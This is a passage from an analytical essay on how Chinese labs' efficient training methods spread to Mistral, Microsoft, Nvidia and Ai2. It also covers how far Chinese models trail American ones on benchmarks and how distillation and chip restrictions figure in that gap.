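| Numbers representing each token | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Numbers in MLA's latent vector | 512 | 512 |
| Routed experts | 256 | 128 |
| Experts used per token | 8, plus 1 shared | 4, plus 1 shared |

ApX isn't wholly reliable (it expands MLA as "Multi-Layer Attention"), but Raschka also lists Mistral Large 3 among the models with MLA, and Nvidia confirms that the model has about half as many experts per layer as R1. So many identical numbers can hardly be a coincidence. Mistral had previously used grouped-query attention, and it could buy any chip on the market. It trained the new model on Nvidia's Hopper chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. A lab therefore doesn't need to be under an embargo to want MLA, although Mistral is much smaller than the leading American labs.

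### What Microsoft took and left

Microsoft is a better test of what a rich lab gains. It trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has about a trillion parameters, on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. For reinforcement learning, Microsoft AI started from DeepSeek's GRPO, added ByteDance's change of counting every token equally, and then made two changes of its own to keep long training runs stable. At first it used the prompt from the R1 paper. It also used a technique from DeepSeek's V3.2 report to keep training consistent with the way the model samples its answers.

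Microsoft was more selective about the model itself. It shortened the lists of numbers that it sends to the experts from 3,328 to 3,072 because DeepSeek's DeepEP software needs their length to be a multiple of 512. But it used grouped-query attention instead of MLA, with five layers that read only the last 512 tokens for every layer that reads the whole text, a pattern from Google's Gemma 3. Its 8-bit recipe estimates scale factors from the previous 1,024 training steps, as older systems did, instead of scaling small tiles directly as DeepSeek does. Microsoft also found that DeepSeek's way of balancing the load on experts performed about as well as the older penalty when it measured the load over the whole batch.

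Hardware explains some of these choices. In Microsoft's cluster, all exchanges between experts stay among 64 chips on a single NVLink network, so Microsoft doesn't need to limit how many servers a token can reach.

Microsoft's model alternates expert layers with ordinary dense ones, while V3 has experts in nearly every layer. In one experiment, Microsoft tested a layout like V3's, with experts in every layer and one of them shared. It calculated that its own layout would need 1.03 times as many operations to reach the same quality, but only 0.82 times as much training time on its machines, so switching would have set Microsoft back. The test covers only one design choice, but it shows how a method that suits one lab can be of little or no use to another.

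### Nvidia and Ai2

Nvidia has also used several Chinese methods in its own Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses many small experts plus shared ones, a design it credits to a 2024 DeepSeek paper. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a set of specialist models using GRPO, with 16 answers per question.

Nvidia then combined the specialists into one model with a method from Xiaomi, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced as multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The model being trained writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject rates every token. Training then makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the model did, and less likely if it gives it a lower one. The advantage of a token is simply

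log(specialist's probability) − log(model's probability).

Unlike in GRPO, each token therefore gets its own advantage. Nvidia had already used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its models with the data and code behind them. *Olmo 3* (2025) builds its reinforcement learning on GRPO and adds corrections from DAPO and Dr. GRPO.

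| Method | Published | Used in | Report on the model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | May 2024 | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 19 months |
| Small and shared experts | early 2024 | Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | almost 2 years |
| GRPO | February 2024 | Olmo 3 | December 2025 | 22 months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 28 months |
| Multi-teacher distillation | January 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 5 months |

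These delays are upper limits, since a lab may use a method long before it reports on a finished model. Researchers in Singapore had already corrected GRPO thirteen months after its publication. The one method from 2026 spread much faster than the older ones, perhaps because Western labs now read Chinese reports more closely, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

Two of DeepSeek's techniques have spread less widely. Sparse attention seems to have been adopted mainly within China. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses it along with MLA, according to Raschka, and Alibaba has used a similar indexer. Microsoft kept the older method instead of adopting the 8-bit recipe, and Nvidia moved on to 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports pretraining in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, with a loss within 0.4% of the 16-bit result on average. That format needs Blackwell chips, which Chinese labs can't legally buy, so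 Nvidia had a better option than the one DeepSeek published.

### Building on the models themselves

A company that uses a finished Chinese model benefits from the compute used to train it as well as the methods. Before MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft released a model that it had made by training DeepSeek-R1 further, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. Microsoft has since moved away from this approach, and it stresses that MAI-Thinking-1 learned nothing from other companies' models. Nvidia used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge answers to maths and science questions while training one of its specialist models.

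It is hard to tell how common this is. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, but that US patents almost never do, though they frequently mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. They suspect that lawyers and compliance departments remove the Chinese names, and that patents therefore understate how much American companies use these models. They may be right, but a paper that mentions Qwen may only be comparing it with something else. US patent applications also normally stay secret for 18 months, and Chinese models became popular later than ChatGPT and Llama, so some patents that mention them may not have been published yet.

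Most of these users are not leading AI companies. A free Chinese model helps a small American firm keep up with OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't help those two companies stay ahead of DeepSeek.

### What outsiders can't see

Mistral, Microsoft, Nvidia and Ai2 all publish technical reports, but none of them makes the strongest American models. The labs that do are secretive, and Pilz and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to estimate how efficiently those labs use their chips. Their methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

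Outsiders can't tell whether a closed lab that uses multi-head latent attention (MLA) today got it from DeepSeek's paper. The lab gained from the paper only if it didn't already have the method, and the size of that gain depends on how useful MLA is on its own hardware.

Amodei's essay contains a small hint that at least one of DeepSeek's methods was new to Anthropic. Amodei singles out V3's handling of the KV cache as particularly innovative and says that Anthropic certainly took notice. He would be less likely to write that if Anthropic had been using the same method for a year. But he also says that American labs will apply DeepSeek's methods "to the extent that" they haven't already discovered them, which leaves open whether they had.

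### Why Chinese labs publish

Publishing could let the leader cancel the follower's gain, so it would look like a mistake if DeepSeek's only aim were to catch up. Jin and colleagues point to government policy. Chinese policy documents link openness to a larger community of developers, Chinese influence over technical standards, and self-reliance, since nobody can cut off a model that runs on a company's own machines. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly called for more open-source development. These goals explain why the government approves of openness, but they don't show that any particular lab publishes to serve them.

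Publishing also has practical benefits. Jin and colleagues found that in every size class, the best version that outsiders had trained further matched or beat the official open models. Outsiders improve methods as well. DeepSeek adopted the Singapore group's simplification of DualPipe, which it might never have got if it had kept the code secret. A lab with too few chips also gives up less by releasing a model, because it couldn't serve all the potential users anyway. DeepSeek, for example, was rationing free use in November 2026.

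Other Chinese labs probably gain the most. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a larger version of DeepSeek's design, as Raschka notes, and Huawei arrived at almost the same dimensions as DeepSeek's V3 for its own model. These labs have similar chips and face the same shortage, so a method that suits DeepSeek is likely to suit them too. Publishing can therefore strengthen Chinese AI as a whole while reducing DeepSeek's advantage at home.

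Chinese labs have also used American work on 8-bit formats, Muon and 4-bit experts, and some American companies still publish a great deal. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), for example, introduced LatentMoE, which shortens each token's list of numbers before sending it to the experts. Microsoft adopted it within six months, partly to reduce traffic between chips. Nvidia developed this method even though it has plenty of the fast links that the H800 lacked. It sells chips to companies that train models, so it has a reason to publish that OpenAI and Anthropic don't share.

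The closed American labs, though, can read DeepSeek's papers and publish little in return. Suppose that both sides get the full threefold gain from a method DeepSeek publishes, and that the leader also has an unpublished method worth 2x. The leader then has 20 times as much effective compute as DeepSeek, and its lead is 1.3 years instead of one. Distillation from the closed models offsets some of this advantage.

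## How close are Chinese models, and how much of that is due to these techniques?

Chinese models have trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. If efficient methods and distillation have shortened the American lead, these scores should reflect it.

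### The gap since 2023

The gap between US and Chinese models hasn't shrunk steadily. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the US think tank SCSP, estimates from Epoch's chart that China was about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 behind in January 2025, when R1 came out, and about 9 behind by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, at 158.

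SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle between open and closed models in which a leading lab finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. This has happened with early scaling, reasoning models and agents, so the size of the gap depends partly on when someone measures it.

The best American model still leads the best Chinese one in users' preferences, but by much less than in 2023. On the website Arena, users compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. Fortune (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the American lead in Arena ratings fell from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons, and a 39-point lead about 56%. The report also gives the 39-point lead as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because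 the scale has no natural zero.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek-V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI had earlier evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a smaller gap for V4. According to NDTV, it found V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

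### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in months

R1's estimated lag behind American models depends heavily on how the gap in scores is converted into time. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it scored about 139 on Epoch's index. The American record had risen from 136.64, set by OpenAI's o1-mini on 12 September 2024, to 142.67, set by o1 on 17 December. No American record was exactly 139, so the date the United States reached that level depends on how "reached" is defined.

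| Way of measuring R1's lag | Result |
|---|---|
| Time since the last US record below R1's score | 4.3 months |
| Time since a straight line between the two US records reached 139 | 3.0 months |
| Time since the first US record above R1's score | 1.1 months |
| Gap in points, divided by the usual rate of US progress | 3.1 months |

The last row uses a rate of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI gives for the period since the first reasoning models. This method needs only two scores and a rate, but the rate changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so the same number of points now represents less time.

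The method can also be badly wrong when progress comes in jumps. At 14 points a year, the 26-point gap of September 2023 would equal 22 months, longer than any gap Epoch AI has measured, and a slower rate from that period would make it even longer. For 2026, Epoch reports that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average 8 points and four months behind closed ones. Eight points would take nearly seven months at the usual rate, so the closed models had evidently gained them unusually fast.

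The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about six months of progress, so a difference of a few months between two studies may be noise.

CAISI's tests also differ from those in most public comparisons. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers had no access to two of them: a private part of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, a software test that CAISI built. Questions from public tests can end up in training data, and labs can tune their models for tests they know. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that V4 did worse in CAISI's tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. CAISI's job includes advancing American leadership in AI, which may be a reason for some caution about its choice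 of tests, though keeping questions private is sensible for any evaluator.

How close Chinese models appear to be depends heavily on which tasks are tested. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026 on the Intelligence Index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis revised the index, adding real software engineering, scientific tasks, harder reasoning and more private questions. A later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was fourth on the old version and is now twelfth, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to a December essay in TMTPost by the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng.

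Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because the ability to work independently for a long time on hard problems matters most in a model today. If that's right, the older version made Chinese models look closer than they were. But converting the 18-point gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the same version. Epoch's rate of 14 points a year can't be used for this, because the two indexes use different scales.

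The figure of "up to nine months", which circulated in late November, is a forecast. It appears in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an analysis for Tom's Hardware. The headline says Chinese models may fall that far behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. The forecast is mild if CAISI was right that V4 was already eight months behind in the spring.

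All these comparisons are between released models. When K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out. The gap between the labs' internal models could have been larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

### What distillation contributes

The Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne describes a typical case of distillation from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

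On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic, which attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four companies. SCSP gives the breakdown:

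| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Anthropic says the exchanges went through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. These are allegations by a competitor, and they cover different periods for different companies. They also leave out any distillation from OpenAI's or Google's models.

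DeepSeek published most of the efficient methods that other labs have copied, and CAISI judged its V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Yet Anthropic attributed less than 1% as many exchanges to DeepSeek as to Alibaba, so the number of exchanges doesn't determine a model's quality. DeepSeek's small number also doesn't prove that distillation contributed little, because the Shanghai researchers needed only 5,000 answers, a thirtieth of DeepSeek's count.

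Reuters's sources disagree about how important distillation is. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides had an interest in their answers, since American officials had complained about distillation to Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and people close to the developers have reason to credit them. SCSP, which wants stronger measures against distillation, accepts that Chinese engineering has made real gains and that these can't be separated from the effects of distillation using benchmark scores.

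Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to treating distillation as a national practice, since American companies had at the time accused only three of China's many labs. Its author had visited most of the leading ones. Later accusations cover more companies, but the objection still applies to any estimate that assumes every Chinese model got the same share of its ability from distillation.

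In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Beren, who works at Zyphra, another AI company that distils, says labs prefer distillation to hiring human experts because it is far cheaper.

However, a good starting point can save a lot of computing power. With a method like GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries and writes 64 answers per group, only about 6% of its groups will contain a correct answer. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in twenty, about 96% will. So even if Beren is right about where most of the improvement happens, distillation may still determine whether a lab with few chips has enough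 computing power to achieve it.

### Chips that the official numbers miss

A lab that uses more chips than outsiders know about looks more efficient than it is. If a model took twice as much computing as people assume, its training was half as efficient as it appears.

Axios reports that Chinese companies obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks, and Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that DeepSeek could get "noncompliant" chips. Neither account establishes how many chips were used for any particular model. Renting chips was a legal alternative until November 2026. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also reportedly depended on chips abroad, so it is weaker evidence of what a lab can do without good hardware. Its linear attention and other methods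 may still have helped it use that hardware well.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, sort the sources of Chinese capability by whether China could keep them without the United States. Domestic chips, staff and data are homegrown. Smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from the United States and help from American models are not. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to restrict.

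Efficient methods don't clearly belong to either group. DeepSeek's FP8 training built on work by Microsoft and Nvidia, and Moonshot adapted Muon from American work. But making those ideas work at full scale took skilled engineers, and China has many. Chinese publications received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American ones, according to Fortune. Liang said DeepSeek's V2 team included nobody who had returned from abroad, so that model's methods can't have come from returning researchers.

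### How much is left for efficiency?

The best test would compare how much computing Chinese and American labs need to train equally capable models. The leading American labs don't publish their figures, so the best direct comparison is with Meta, which wasn't the leading American developer. DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's own tests, with about a tenth of the computation per token and about as many tokens. Most of that saving comes from mixture of experts, a design that Google had already scaled up. Amodei estimated that V3 was roughly in line with the industry's trend of falling costs.

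Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency for K3 suggests the same. If costs across the industry fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, they halve every six months, which is the usual gap between Moonshot's major models. Moonshot would then have needed a twofold gain just to keep up, not much less than it achieved.

Another approach is to estimate how far behind Chinese labs would be if only computing power mattered. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. The simple lead model converts a tenfold difference in compute into an expected lag in months. Subtracting the measured average lag of seven months gives the amount that other advantages must have made up.

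| Growth in effective compute per year | Lead expected from 10x compute | Measured gap | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months | 2.6x |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 7 months | 4.5x |

This calculation is rough because spending on compute includes serving customers, and MiniMax and Zhipu didn't make the best Chinese model throughout the period. By this estimate, a factor of about three to five would be enough to explain why Chinese models are closer to American ones than we would expect from their chip budgets. That factor includes the effects of efficient methods, but also of distillation, unrecorded chips and anything else that helps a follower. It excludes methods that help American labs just as much, since they leave the gap unchanged.

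Benchmark scores may also miss much of what DeepSeek's techniques do. Multi-head latent attention and V4's compressed attention mainly make answers cheaper, which a test that counts correct answers doesn't measure. CAISI did compare costs, and DeepSeek's advantage was smaller than its reputation suggests. V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across all seven. These costs depend on what each company charges, so they measure efficiency imperfectly, but they suggest that an American lab with plenty of chips can also make a cheap model when it wants to.

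### What the clampdown can reveal

Since the autumn of 2026, American AI companies have been blocking distillation more effectively while the US government has been restricting overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two as a combined threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, we won't be able to tell from the gap alone which of the two caused it.

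A wider gap might not mean that Chinese progress had slowed. Qi suggests that American labs are pulling ahead because their models increasingly help to build the next ones, which would widen the gap even if Chinese labs kept improving at their old rate. Researchers would need to track Chinese models' scores on a fixed set of tests as well as their distance from the leader. Kimi's fall in the Artificial Analysis ranking is not evidence about the overseas rule, because the revised tests came out before the rule took effect.

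Differences between companies are more informative. A source blamed distillation safeguards for part of Z.ai's delay, while Tencent blames a shortage of chips. If Z.ai recovers and Tencent doesn't, that would suggest computing power is the tighter limit, though the two companies also differ in money, staff and the size of the models they plan. DeepSeek would be a useful third case because Anthropic recorded so little distillation by it, but too little is known about its access to chips for a firm conclusion.

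Other signs relate to only one of the restrictions. The Business Times reported that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The chip rule seems to have reduced demand quickly, though prices can fall for other reasons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts of suspicious accounts could help show whether distillation has decreased, but a falling count might also mean that the accounts had become harder to detect.

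Continued progress at the same pace would be easier to interpret than a slowdown. The restrictions may take a year or more to have a visible effect, because Chinese labs can keep using the models and data they already have. If Chinese models still improve as fast after that, and the restrictions have held, then neither distillation nor rented American chips can have been essential, and homegrown methods, chips and staff would explain most of the progress.
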